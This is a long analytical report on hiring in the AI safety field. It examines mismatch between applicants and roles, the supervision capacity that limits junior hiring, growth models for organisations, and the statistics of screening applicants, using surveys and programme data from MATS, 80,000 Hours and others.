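The two Zambian posters differed only in how much they stressed career prospects. The prospects themselves were the same for everyone, and neither poster mentioned pay. But Ashraf and colleagues cite a study by Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) in which higher civil-service salaries attracted better-qualified applicants who were just as public-spirited. Selection may explain the difference. An employer that can recognise the ablest people in a bigger pool loses little by making a job more attractive, but one that chooses almost at random will end up with less committed staff. BRAC had only two or three applicants per post, so it couldn't be very selective. Ghatak lists as an open question how to screen for ability and motivation together when neither is visible.

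### When one person is worth more than a hundred

Qualified people may differ enormously in how much they contribute, while the discussion so far has considered only whether a qualified person fills a post.

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models work where a mistake at any step can ruin the whole product. The name comes from the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. If each worker's quality is the probability that they do their step correctly, multiplying those probabilities gives the probability that every step goes right.

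Suppose a project has ten steps, each done by a different person, and succeeds only if every step does. If nine of the people are 99% reliable, replacing a tenth who is 80% reliable with one who is 99% reliable raises the chance of success from 73% to 90%. If the other nine are only 80% reliable, the same replacement raises it from 11% to 13%. The strongest teams therefore have the most to gain from another excellent person and the most to lose from a mediocre one.

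This also explains why an employer doesn't hire weaker candidates at lower pay. Kremer's example is a construction firm that needs a bricklayer as good as its carpenters and electricians. The firm will interview several people for one post and turn most down. It could in theory offer an unsuitable bricklayer a lower wage, but a wage low enough to make up for the damage from their work would be far below what they could earn elsewhere, and might be negative.

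Sherwin Rosen's 1981 theory of superstars adds another reason. *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* (Clement 2002) explains it with the singer Enrico Caruso. Before the phonograph, most people heard only their local singers, but recordings let Caruso reach listeners around the world. Research is similar because any number of people can use a published result, so one very good paper may be worth more to a field than several mediocre papers on the same question.

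An employer can badly want one more excellent person and have little use for the next hundred applicants only if quantity cannot make up for quality, just as two mediocre chefs cannot cook as well as one good chef. Autor (2026), in *Superstars and Mediocrities*, calls this indivisibility, because nobody can combine many workers into one "super-worker".

In many jobs, two mediocre workers can do about as much as one excellent worker. Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* gives gardening, house cleaning and basic accounting as examples. An employer in these fields that can't find an excellent worker should hire two mediocre ones and pay each of them less.

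Research may sometimes be like this too. Suppose an outstanding researcher has a 50% chance of solving a problem and an ordinary one has a 10% chance. If seven ordinary researchers work independently, there is a 52% chance that at least one succeeds, and with a hundred it is almost certain. Extra people add much less if they all make the same mistake, or if nobody can recognise the right answer or has time to check every attempt.

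Employers can place a high value on known stars even if talent isn't rare. Terviö (2009), in *Superstars and mediocrities*, argues that firms bid too much for people with a track record and try out too few newcomers, so firms may be causing some of the scarcity themselves.

### What to look for in the evidence

All of these explanations are compatible with a low acceptance rate, so the rate doesn't help in choosing between them. They differ in other ways that could be observed.

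| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | Empty posts and surplus applicants occur in different kinds of job. Pay is higher where people are scarce. Retraining people reduces both problems. | Employers reject many qualified people for the same kind of post that they can't fill. |
| Search frictions | Posts fill eventually. Headhunting, wider advertising and shared lists of candidates produce more hires at the same standard. | Employers have already approached nearly everyone suitable. |
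| Job queues | Employers reject people who could do the job, but fill the post. They don't cut pay, even when applicants offer to accept less. | Posts with long queues of acceptable people stay empty. |
| Work for a cause | Staff earn less than they could elsewhere. Higher pay attracts more applicants, but a smaller share of them care about the purpose. | Higher pay attracts people who are just as committed. |
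| Very unequal value | Employers compete for the same few people, create jobs for them, and leave a post empty rather than take the next-best candidate. | Employers readily hire two ordinary people in place of one excellent person. |

Several of these explanations are probably true at once. An organisation might have an empty senior post because of mismatch and many applicants for a junior one because it pays well. Averages over the whole field would combine these cases, so the evidence has to be about particular kinds of job.

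Raising the pay for a hard-to-fill post would help show why it is empty. If suitable people exist but prefer other work, some should now apply. If almost nobody has the skills, the employer will mostly attract people from similar organisations, which will then have vacancies of their own. If the extra applicants are able but indifferent to the cause, the employer will instead have to screen for commitment.

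Changes over time would also help distinguish a funding cut from a growing mismatch between applicants and jobs. In the US, vacancies usually fall when unemployment rises, a relationship economists call the Beveridge curve. When both rise together, the likely cause is that matching has become less efficient or that more people are losing their jobs. By the same reasoning, a funding cut in AI safety should mean fewer open posts and more people looking for work, while a growing mismatch should mean more of both. This test would require yearly counts of both vacancies and people looking for AI safety jobs.

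## Do the applicants have the skills and experience that open roles require?

Nearly nine in ten of the fellows that Kairos and Constellation expected in 2026 would be training for research, but more than half of the field's job advertisements don't list research as a main skill. The advertisements also tend to be for experienced people, while many fellows are just starting their careers. This is roughly what economists call mismatch, though employers may be asking for some things the work doesn't require.

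### What the advertisements ask for

Żurek analysed 3,654 AI safety and security postings that appeared on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. The board's staff tag each posting with the main skills it needs, often two or three. Research was the most common, at 43% of postings, followed by policy (24%), software engineering (21%), information security (19%) and management (14%). Operations was between 15% and 19%; the exact share is unclear because the tag's meaning changed in mid-2024.

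The mix varies a lot between employers. Żurek sorted the ones that were easy to classify and looked at leadership posts separately, so the last row overlaps with the others.

| Kind of posting | Postings | Most common skills |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | Information security 49%, software engineering 39%, research 37% |
| Non-profits | 440 | Research 47%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| Public institutions | 386 | Policy 55%, research 48%, software engineering 24% |
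| Universities | 229 | Research 86%, policy 22%, information security 20% |
| Leadership posts, any employer | 349 | Management 52%, operations 36%, policy 34% |

Research is the most widely requested skill, and nearly half of the policy and software engineering postings list it. But only 8.6% of leadership postings are tagged for research, and AI companies ask for information security skills more often than research skills.

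These figures measure what employers advertise, not what they struggle to find. A post that filled in a week counts the same as one that stayed open for a year. Many senior jobs are never posted on public job boards, and one advertisement may be for several hires. The UK's AI Security Institute alone accounts for 215 of the 386 public-sector postings.

The tags also don't record seniority. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) does, for 69 openings taken directly from eight organisations' own hiring systems on 17 June 2026. 46% had an explicitly senior title, such as director or chief of staff. Only 6% were open to early-career applicants, meaning that the title included a word like "intern" or "junior" or the advertisement asked for no more than two years' experience.

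The sample is very small. Six per cent of 69 jobs is about four, so four more internships that day would have nearly doubled the share. Almost half of the titles didn't indicate seniority, so some of those jobs may also have been open to beginners. Only 11 advertisements stated a minimum number of years of experience, and the median was four. Anthropic's job board had a similar share of early-career posts, but most of its jobs are unrelated to safety. The snapshot is decent evidence that junior openings were scarce at these eight employers in June, but the 6% shouldn't be applied to the whole field.

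### What employers say they lack

80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) summarises answers from 38 people who run organisations in the field. They had the most trouble finding excellent chiefs of staff (people who help a leader run the organisation), people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who already knew the field. A technical research fellowship doesn't produce any of these.

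The leaders were less strict about years of experience than the snapshot suggests. They considered one to three years of policy experience plenty for a policy job. Several said that, outside technical research, a short course or fellowship could give enough context to someone who was talented or had one to three years of relevant work experience.

BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, interviewed more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that the main difficulty was finding people who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk. Its example profiles include an engineer who can turn vague requirements into a working system, and a policy lead who has worked directly with government and knows how to get a proposal in front of the right people.

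BlueDot's managers would accept "a few impressive projects" in place of a long career. They wanted someone who would need little direction, partly because the people who could give it are scarce. The experience people need before they can work that way varies widely, from as little as two years to more than ten. An applicant who meets the stated minimum may therefore still fall well short of what the employer wants.

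Neither organisation published how many respondents gave each answer. 80,000 Hours wrote to encourage job hunters, and BlueDot ended its piece by recommending its own course, so both had some reason to make the hiring requirements look achievable.

### Three types of researcher

Applicants for research jobs are also mismatched with the open roles. In 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior people in AI safety for MATS and sorted researchers into three types.

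- **Connectors** link theory to experiments and come up with new directions for research.
- **Iterators** run many experiments quickly, usually within a direction that somebody else has set, and learn from each result what to try next.
- **Amplifiers** know enough to do research themselves but are at their best managing people and projects or explaining the work.

Safety teams at the frontier companies mostly wanted experienced Iterators, because they had a long backlog of experiments to run. Groups with fewer than ten staff also wanted Iterators most, because such groups usually exist to pursue their founder's idea and a second Connector would have little to do. As groups approached 20 staff, they began to need Amplifiers to manage everyone.

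Few employers wanted Connectors, unless they had experience and a record of good ideas, but many applicants to MATS and similar programmes hoped to become one. One interviewee told yams and colleagues that another "big ideas" person would be useful only if the ideas were really good, and that many such people didn't have good ones. A large pool of research applicants can therefore contain few people suited to the typical research job.

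John Teichman updated these findings for MATS in late 2025 through 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. Iterators were still in demand, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over more of the routine experimental work.

Teichman called research taste perhaps the most important skill and the hardest to teach. It is the ability to recognise a promising direction, plan a project of sensible size and decide what to do first without constant guidance. Someone without it can carry out a good plan but needs someone else to supply it.

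Experienced researchers often disagree about which research ideas show good taste. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI safety researchers score research proposals written by a language model, then measured how often they preferred the same proposal in a pair. They agreed 53% of the time before any discussion, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after they had talked in pairs, counting only the judgements they felt strongly confident about. Some disputes were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the proposal.

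Judging written proposals is only one part of taste, and proposals that answer the same question may be close in quality. Even so, employers who reject applicants for lacking taste would probably disagree with one another about many of those applicants.

Frontier companies also have jobs that almost no fellow can get. For example, when researchers find a way to make a model give fewer harmful answers, engineers have to make sure that the model hasn't become worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right before the company can use the method in a product. This takes years of software engineering experience, and outsiders can't practise it because it depends on the company's own systems. So the companies tend to fill these posts with engineers they already employ, who know the code and the standards. Teichman found that outside fellows have a better chance at the research posts,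 especially if they are experts in something specific, such as testing language models.

Policy candidates can also know their subject without knowing how government works. Teichman's interviewees described technically strong candidates who didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how a rule gets made. They thought people learned much of this only by working in government. Teichman did few governance interviews, but policy experience was also among the hardest things to find in the 80,000 Hours survey. A person can acquire it in a few years, though probably not in a three-month research fellowship.

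### The generalist gap

In AI safety, a generalist is someone who works in operations, management, programmes or communications rather than research. *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (Topaz, agucova and Bates, April 2026) argues that generalist posts are now the hardest to fill. It says that a research post often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research post may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom no more than five meet the core requirements: strong mission alignment, a good deal of context and general competence.

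They based this on their own hiring, two years of running training programmes, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders. They named no employers and published no counts from individual hiring rounds. They also had a reason to stress the gap, because they were announcing a new programme for generalists, run by Kairos and Constellation.

80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* also lists research managers and executives among the people the field lacks, especially anyone who has managed and grown a team of 30 or more. It adds that a good research manager needn't be a great researcher, but that people who care about AI safety usually want to do research themselves. The article draws on a conversation with Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS and also guided Teichman's study. Żurek warns that much of the public writing on hiring comes from a small group in which Kidd and MATS are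 prominent, so these reports are less independent than they look.

Some support jobs are easier to fill. Topaz and colleagues separate "hard ops", such as finance, law and human resources, from "soft ops", such as managing programmes or finding and developing staff. Employers can usually hire an experienced accountant who has never thought about AI safety. They are reluctant to hire a programme manager who hasn't, because that job involves judging which projects matter.

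For soft ops, employers face the choice Żurek described between committed juniors and uncommitted seniors. A grantmaker who had also started young told Żurek that the committed junior is usually the better choice there, because experience doesn't bring commitment or initiative and a young person has time to learn. Hiring a beginner as head of operations is riskier. A good head of operations may allow an organisation to take on several more researchers, and a beginner could hold all of them up.

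Committed juniors also have few ways to get the experience employers require before trusting someone with critical work. A would-be researcher can take a course, join SPAR, then try for MATS and a junior post, and each step gives the next employer something to judge. A would-be generalist typically runs a university group and hopes for a job offer. Topaz and colleagues counted about 20 fellowships for research and seven for everything else. They estimated that only five to ten generalists a year get jobs in fieldbuilding (recruiting, training and placing other people) through the existing routes.

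The new programme, the Generator Residency, offered 15 to 30 people three months of training and project work. It received about 1,500 applications, according to a correction in the comments on the announcement, which would mean an acceptance rate of 1% to 2%. Plenty of people want to be generalists, then, but employers consider few of them ready.

Not every employer has this problem. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with people on the employers' side. One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who looked qualified to go forward. That is hard to reconcile with a range of none to five unless many of the 20 would have failed later, as some might have. Another organisation found that applicants with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, which are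 short periods of real work before a permanent offer, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. In an earlier round of interviews by the same researchers, the leader of a small research organisation said that hiring operations staff was not one of its main problems, because it had just filled its latest gap through a personal referral.

### Is context a real requirement?

The size of the generalist gap depends heavily on what counts as qualified. The professionals in *New talent is coming to AI safety* had an average of 15 years' experience. If people like them can learn what they need to know about AI safety in a few weeks, employers could fill many of their open roles with applicants they now reject.

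Several participants in that earlier round of interviews said that, for most generalist roles, a competent senior professional can gain a working knowledge of AI safety in weeks, whereas professional judgement and outside contacts take years to build. One organisation, for example, hired a senior person with no AI safety background to manage its relations with outside institutions. That person learned enough within weeks and made the organisation work much better.

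A commenter who had run a regional AI safety group was "pretty skeptical" of this. He doubted that anyone could learn so fast without a lot of individual mentoring, which he didn't think anybody provided, and he suspected that people who made the claim had low standards. He also argued that although an accountant may be content to remain an accountant, most people expect to be promoted. An employer that hires someone who doesn't understand its strategy must therefore either hold that person back or eventually let them help set it.

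The comments on the generalist post contain much the same argument. Someone who does soft ops at a think tank covering dozens of subjects said that a really good manager could get up to speed in any of them within two or three weeks, and that management was harder to teach. A co-author of the post replied that a programme manager in a small AI safety organisation makes strategic decisions almost every week, and that people who don't understand the field well tend to make the wrong ones. In his experience, newcomers needed months to reach the required level, and often never did. He accepted that context matters less in larger organisations, where jobs are more specialised. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers*, a person who runs educational programmes said they had struggled with outside hires because "context turned out to matter a lot".

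Part of the trouble is that "context" can mean several things. One is knowing the field's vocabulary and its well-known people, which a newcomer can learn quickly and most jobs hardly require. One hiring manager in AI governance said in another forum discussion that he didn't care about such knowledge, but he did need people to take AI risk seriously and to have thought about the possibility that very capable AI would arrive soon. That requirement is closer to mission alignment, and an employer can easily mistake someone who hasn't learned the vocabulary for someone who doesn't care about AI risk.

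Context can also mean being able to tell which of two plausible projects is worth doing. This probably does take months to learn, and it matters most when nobody more knowledgeable will check the decision. A small organisation hiring its only programme manager has good reason to require it. The case is much weaker for finance, events or a specialist post in a team of 50, and an employer who requires deep context for these jobs is probably turning away people who could do the work.

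All of this evidence is testimony, and nobody appears to have compared how outsiders and insiders perform in the same kind of job after six months or a year. Each side's estimate of how long it takes to learn the context also fits the training it offers. BlueDot calls context the biggest barrier for capable people and offers a free 30-hour course to overcome it, while Kairos and Constellation think it takes longer and offer a three-month residency.

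### How AI tools are changing demand

AI is taking over some of the work that once let junior researchers prove themselves. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) sorts AI safety research into four kinds, from easiest to hardest to automate: well-specified execution, such as implementing a method from a published paper or running an experiment with fixed settings; open-ended work with familiar methods; turning a vague worry into a precise question; and deciding which questions are worth studying.

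In March 2026, Africa expected AI to do nearly all of the first kind of work within six to twelve months, and advised against hiring or funding people mainly to do it. Africa also expected that judgement about what to work on would take longer than 18 months to automate, and that senior researchers with good taste would become more valuable as their ideas became easier to carry out. The speed of AI progress makes the first prediction easy to believe. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that the model Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's benchmark could measure.

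Teichman's interviewees had already noticed that senior engineers could see when a model had produced badly designed code and tell it what to fix, while junior engineers often accepted the code as it was and somebody later had to rewrite it. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. When a commenter asked how well the 2024 report had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked. Its impression was that companies still wanted Iterators but expected AI to do much of their work, so they were looking for people who could also set a direction or had exceptional taste.

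Usage data partly support this. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. People typically decided what to do and Claude decided how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction. But expertise in a subject isn't the same as seniority, and people in every major occupation completed coding tasks. A young researcher who knows one topic very well might gain as much from these tools as a senior engineer, and a policy specialist can now build things that once needed a programmer.

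AI models may soon develop good research taste too, so an employer that now hires only for judgement is taking a risk. On the benchmark that Baig and colleagues published in August 2026, the best model picked the better of two proposals 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. It reached 69% when the two proposals addressed different questions. The test had only 92 pairs, so each score could be off by about ten percentage points, and newer models have come out since.

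An ordinary hiring slump, rather than AI, probably explains part of the shortage of junior openings. Osmani's *Earning taste and judgment* cites Indeed Hiring Lab figures showing that technology job advertisements with junior and standard titles had fallen 34% since early 2020, against 19% for senior and managerial ones. Both fell, and the comparison starts well before AI could write much useful code. The slump may also be sending more young programmers towards AI safety, which would increase competition for junior posts even if their number stayed the same.

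In AI safety itself, the evidence of a shift is still mostly employers' expectations. Żurek's published figures combine three years of postings, so they can't show whether demand for juniors has fallen, and the June snapshot covers a single day. If employers do cut junior research posts, they will save some supervision time now but have fewer experienced researchers to hire in five years, unless AI can do the senior work too by then.

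## Why does the number of supervisors limit how many juniors can be hired?

Each junior researcher needs a senior colleague who has time to help choose the project, notice when an experiment has gone wrong and read drafts. Senior staff can direct only a limited number of juniors well. An organisation can reach this limit, its supervision capacity, while it still has money for salaries and plenty of good applicants.

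Teichman's report for MATS argues that the number of supervisors limits junior hiring across much of technical AI safety. There are few senior researchers, and each can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of the mentoring suffers. Organisations without time to train anyone hire only people who need very little direction, usually experienced researchers who can set their own agenda and contribute straight away. They also become more afraid of hiring mistakes, because a weak recruit uses up senior researchers' attention, which they can't replace.

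If this is right, the shortage of seniors causes the surplus of juniors. If each senior could have supervised three juniors, for example, six empty senior posts also keep employers from creating 18 junior posts. In a simple mismatch, the empty senior posts would not reduce the number of junior posts.

Teichman conducted all 23 interviews and wrote up the overall impressions. MATS picked the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, which included funders, think tanks, AI companies, non-profits and government bodies. The report is mainly about technical research, and it doesn't say how many interviewees complained about supervision or how many juniors they thought one senior could direct.

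MATS has an interest in the answer because it trains juniors, and its report calls fellowships crucial and ends by inviting donations. But MATS gains little by saying that employers can't absorb juniors, so that part of the report is easier to believe. A team lead at Coefficient Giving made a similar point about grantmaking in the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. The lead said that people straight out of university had done very well on the team, but it could take only so many before it needed more experienced managers.

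### How fast supervisors can multiply

Suppose ten seniors each supervise three juniors, for a total of 30 junior places. After two years, a third of the juniors are ready to supervise others, and the other 20 can work on their own. If nobody leaves, there are then 20 seniors and 60 junior places. Doubling every two years is growth of about 41% a year.

More generally, suppose each senior supervises *k* juniors. After *T* years, a share *p* of the juniors have become supervisors and a share *q* of the original seniors have left. The number of junior places is then multiplied by 1 − *q* + *kp*, and the *T*-th root of that is the yearly growth factor.

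| Assumptions | Places at the start | Places after training | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three juniors per senior, two years' training, a third become supervisors | 30 | 60 | 41% |
| Two juniors per senior | 20 | 33 | 29% |
| Six juniors per senior | 60 | 180 | 73% |
| Six juniors per senior, but only a sixth become supervisors | 60 | 120 | 41% |
| Four years' training | 30 | 60 | 19% |
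| Half of the new supervisors leave for industry | 30 | 45 | 22% |
| The same, and three of the original ten seniors also leave | 30 | 36 | 10% |

Giving each senior twice as many juniors immediately creates more places. But if the juniors then get so little attention that they are half as likely to learn to supervise, the number of supervisors grows no faster than before. Departures also slow growth considerably, because each supervisor who leaves removes three junior places and the supervisors those juniors might have become.

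The model may overestimate how many juniors can be hired. If the 20 juniors who don't become supervisors still need supervision after two years, they will occupy 20 of the 60 places, leaving only 40 for newcomers.

Now suppose that 600 people apply for the first 30 places, so 570 are rejected. If applications also grow by 41% a year, 1,200 people will apply for the 60 places two years later. The acceptance rate will still be 5%, but 1,140 people will be rejected. If applications double every year instead, 2,400 people will apply and the acceptance rate will fall to 2.5%. In that case 2,340 people will be rejected, about four times as many as two years earlier, even though the number of places has doubled.

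AI safety seems to be attracting applicants faster than it is adding researchers. According to Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), applications to MATS from mentors were growing 50% a year and applications from fellows even faster, while the number of researchers in the field grew only 25% a year. If applications for junior places grew 50% a year and the number of places grew 25%, an acceptance rate of 5% would fall to 2% in five years.

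*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts the growth of technical staff at 21% a year, about half the rate in the basic model. The row in which half of the new supervisors leave for industry gives almost the same rate, but so would many other combinations of assumptions. A lack of money could also have limited growth to that rate, so the match is not evidence that a shortage of supervisors did.

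### What fast growth costs

Some organisations have grown much faster than this. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Kidd said Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year and that MATS and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, were doubling. After raising over $30 million, FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

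A team can triple in a year if each member takes on two newcomers. Everyone then has to supervise, including people who joined the year before, and by the end two thirds of the team have been there for less than a year.

Growing quickly is easier when the newcomers are already experienced. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, report that SecureBio's AI team, which tests whether AI models make biological harm easier, tripled in 2025 and could then run several large projects at once. This is the team's own account, but it suggests that rapid growth needn't overwhelm an organisation. The recruits added to what Mueller and Donoughe call a roster of world-class scientists and engineers, so many of them probably needed little supervision. Other employers can do the same only while there are experienced people to hire, and hiring them from one another doesn't increase the number of supervisors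 in the field.

Growth most directly requires more of senior people's time. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that some people at OpenAI manage 10 to 20 others, and that one manager on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. At MATS, a research manager meets each fellow for about 30 minutes a week, according to *About my Job*. Meetings of that length would take an hour and a half a week with three people and nine hours with 18, not counting time spent reading their work.

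So one manager can have 18 reports only if most of them can work largely alone. That may be why the frontier companies' wide teams haven't created many openings for beginners. Kidd said that once an organisation is growing fast, the main question about a candidate is whether they are good enough to justify the extra management and could soon take on some of it.

Adding managers also takes up management time. In *About my Job*, a research manager says that since being promoted and starting to manage other research managers, they look after half as many fellows.

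Coordination also gets harder as a team grows. Five people can form 10 pairs, ten people 45 and twenty people 190, and any pair may need to share information. *Don't grow your org fast*, an essay by a long-serving employee of Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, says the main change comes at ten or twelve people, when not everyone can take part in a single meeting any more. It also argues that small teams can change course more easily. When Lightcone decided that its website mattered less than bringing people together in person, all but one of its five or six staff switched to that work. The author doubts that an organisation with 20 or 40 engineers could have done the same.

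80,000 Hours has taken on some of these burdens. It reached 50 staff in early 2026, 15 of them in operations, according to its *Half-year update* (2026). It was also setting up a separate recruiting function to support its hiring managers. In late 2025 its headhunting team, which finds candidates for other organisations, did less of that work so that it could hire a specialist for itself.

Growth may also lower standards. *Don't grow your org fast* describes a fault at Lightcone, something like a site outage, that the team traced to a decision by a candidate on trial. The colleague who approved the decision was also fairly new and hadn't yet absorbed one of the team's main principles.

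People in the field disagree about whether MATS's growth has had this effect. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, one critic said that the typical participant had been getting worse for several cohorts, and that half of participants could not really explain by the end why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd disagreed, saying that mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements had consistently improved.

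A later analysis by MATS (2026) doesn't support either of them very well. Mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from the sixth cohort to the ninth, which is some evidence against a general decline but not evidence of steady improvement. The ratings also can't settle the critic's complaint, which was about people's grasp of the problem rather than their research. A mentor who mainly wants good experiments might give high marks to someone who has never thought about strategy.

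### Could employers find more supervisors?

Employers short of supervisors could train some of their staff to manage, or hire managers from outside. A senior researcher doesn't have to do every part of supervision. In AI safety, someone called a research manager can track progress, help plan the next experiment, notice when a fellow is struggling and arrange access to computers.

*Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract*, written by someone who has worked as a research manager, describes one manager's typical load on a fellowship as five groups, each with one mentor and three or four juniors. At that ratio, the ten seniors in the model would need two research managers. If their help gave each senior time for a fourth junior, the number of places would rise immediately from 30 to 40. If a third of the juniors still became supervisors, yearly growth would rise from 41% to 53%.

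There also seem to be suitable people outside the field. yams and colleagues found in 2024 that Amplifiers, the type best suited to managing, were in good supply in the general job market, and that organisations often succeeded in hiring Amplifiers who had little background in AI safety. 80,000 Hours suggests project managers, people managers and executive coaches. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which works on preventing futures with extreme suffering, advertised in 2026 for a research manager to support researchers who have no line manager. CLR's *Open Position* asks for a strong interest in the subject and enough exposure to discuss the work usefully, but not deep previous involvement.

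The usual explanation is that research managers are scarce too. 80,000 Hours calls them a substantial bottleneck, because the job takes management experience, good interpersonal skills and some familiarity with the research. Kidd compared hiring a great people manager who also has the necessary research experience to hitting two bullseyes. Researchers could learn to manage, but many don't want to. Even *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract*, which encourages them to try managing for three months, says they would make no progress on their own research and might find the work emotionally draining. yams and colleagues saw too few people arriving from other fields or moving up from technical jobs to meet the demand for managers.

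This explains why the posts are hard to fill now, but they may not have to stay that way. Żurek observes in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that leading an AI safety organisation often brings no more reward than doing technical research, whereas in most workplaces people compete to be in charge. Kidd says much the same about status and pay, though as a founder he would benefit if leaders were rewarded more. Employers who need managers but reward research more highly cause part of their own shortage.

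Outside managers can help a junior plan a month's work, but they may not be able to tell whether the research question is worth a month. Someone with research experience still has to judge that, and a good research manager only gives that person more time to do so. Employers could therefore probably supervise more juniors than they do, but they can't increase the number indefinitely by hiring managers.

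### Places can run out before supervisors do

At MATS itself, a shortage of willing supervisors has not been the main limit. For the winter 2024–25 cohort, 87 prospective mentors applied. Together they expected to take 223 fellows, about 2.6 each, but MATS had only about 80 places. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors. According to Kidd, MATS accepted all prospective mentors in summer 2022 but only 27% by winter 2026.

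Being willing to mentor doesn't make someone a good mentor. For MATS's winter 2024–25 cohort, twelve advisers from across the field scored the people who applied to mentor. MATS aimed to accept everyone who averaged at least 7 out of 10, plus some who scored between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, and ended up with 38 mentors. It chose these cut-offs partly to fit the number of places, so it would probably have accepted more mentors if it had had more places.

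Even then, it filled only 77 places. Some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS offered them, and MATS couldn't bring in enough other mentors to make up the difference. There may have been fewer good mentors than one would expect from the 223 requests.

These figures don't refute Teichman's argument about employers, because mentoring a fellow is a much smaller commitment than employing one. The main research phase lasted about ten weeks, somebody else paid for it, and the mentor could decline to take anyone the next time. An employer has to supervise a new member of staff for as long as they need it. A senior researcher might mentor three fellows every summer and still not have time to manage one permanent junior. In that case, fellowships can expand faster than junior jobs, and more people will finish a fellowship with a good reference but no junior job to move into.

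Large organisations can also run out of posts while they still have people available to supervise. Teichman's report for MATS describes some big, established organisations that clearly had the capacity to grow but couldn't because of internal rules on headcount, the number of posts management allows each team. Another research manager would not help such a team unless it also had permission to hire. The report treats these organisations as an exception and doesn't name or count them. But large employers could offer many more junior posts than a non-profit with nine staff, so headcount caps at even a few of them could noticeably reduce the number of openings.

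## How well can selection tell strong candidates from weak ones?

An employer with an open post and someone free to supervise still has to find the right person among the applicants. If few of them are suitable, even a very accurate test can pass more unsuitable people than suitable ones.

Suppose 500 people apply for a job and five of them would do it well. A screen passes 90% of the suitable people and only 5% of the rest. On average, 4.5 suitable people get through, along with about 25 of the 495 unsuitable ones. Only about 15% of those who pass would do the job well.

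Few of the applicants who pass are suitable because unsuitable applicants outnumber suitable ones 99 to 1. The screen is 18 times as likely to pass a suitable applicant as an unsuitable one (90% against 5%), so passing it raises the odds that an applicant is suitable from 1:99 to 18:99, or about a 15% chance. If 50 of the 500 applicants had been suitable, 67% of those who passed the same screen would have been suitable. How far an employer can trust the result therefore depends on the proportion of suitable applicants as well as on the accuracy of the test.

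A second, independent test of the same accuracy multiplies the odds by 18 again. About five people pass both tests, and each has a 77% chance of being suitable. Whether that is high enough to justify an offer depends on how much harm a bad hire would do. A third test would raise the chance to 98%, but each test also rejects one suitable person in ten, so three tests would reject an average of 1.4 of the five suitable applicants. The employer rarely finds out who these false negatives were.

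All this assumes that the tests' errors are unrelated. But a confident person who writes well may impress in both a cover letter and an interview without being able to do the work. The table shows what happens to the 25 unsuitable people from the first round as the overlap in errors grows. In the first three rows, the second test again passes 90% of the suitable people, and in the last row it passes exactly the same people as the first test.

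| Unsuitable people who also pass the second test | Unsuitable people left | Share of those left who are suitable |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (unrelated mistakes) | 1.2 | 77% |
| 20% | 5.0 | 45% |
| 50% | 12.4 | 25% |
| 100% (identical mistakes) | 24.8 | 15% |

An employer may learn more by adding a weaker test that measures something different than by repeating a good test. For example, a second interview with similar questions may add very little.

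### How MATS's scores compare with mentors' choices

In May 2026, MATS examined its own selection process in 31 short analyses covering five cohorts. These are by far the most detailed published analyses of selection in AI safety. However, they are unsigned, and some of the written summaries contradict the tables, which are more reliable. MATS's advice to applicants confirms background details such as the acceptance rate and the use of coding tests, but it doesn't cover how well the tests work.

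The composite score, which combines research, technical and soft skills, largely determined which applicants in the empirical track reached the mentors. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* uses AUC ("area under the curve") to measure how well the score predicted which applicants at least one stream would rank. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one. Random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect prediction would give 1. The imaginary screen in the worked example has an AUC of about 0.93.

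MATS's composite score had an AUC of 0.82 among all 1,683 applicants to the empirical track and 0.68 among the 791 who reached mentor review. The lower figure is a fairer measure because the higher one is inflated, as MATS points out. Applicants whom the score had kept from the mentors could not be ranked, however good they were, so the score partly determined the outcome it was predicting.

Suppose that the scores of suitable and unsuitable people follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.68, an employer that kept 90% of the suitable people would also keep 73% of the unsuitable ones. It would still have 367 of its 500 applicants to consider, compared with 29 under the imaginary screen. Even with an AUC of 0.82, it would have about 250.

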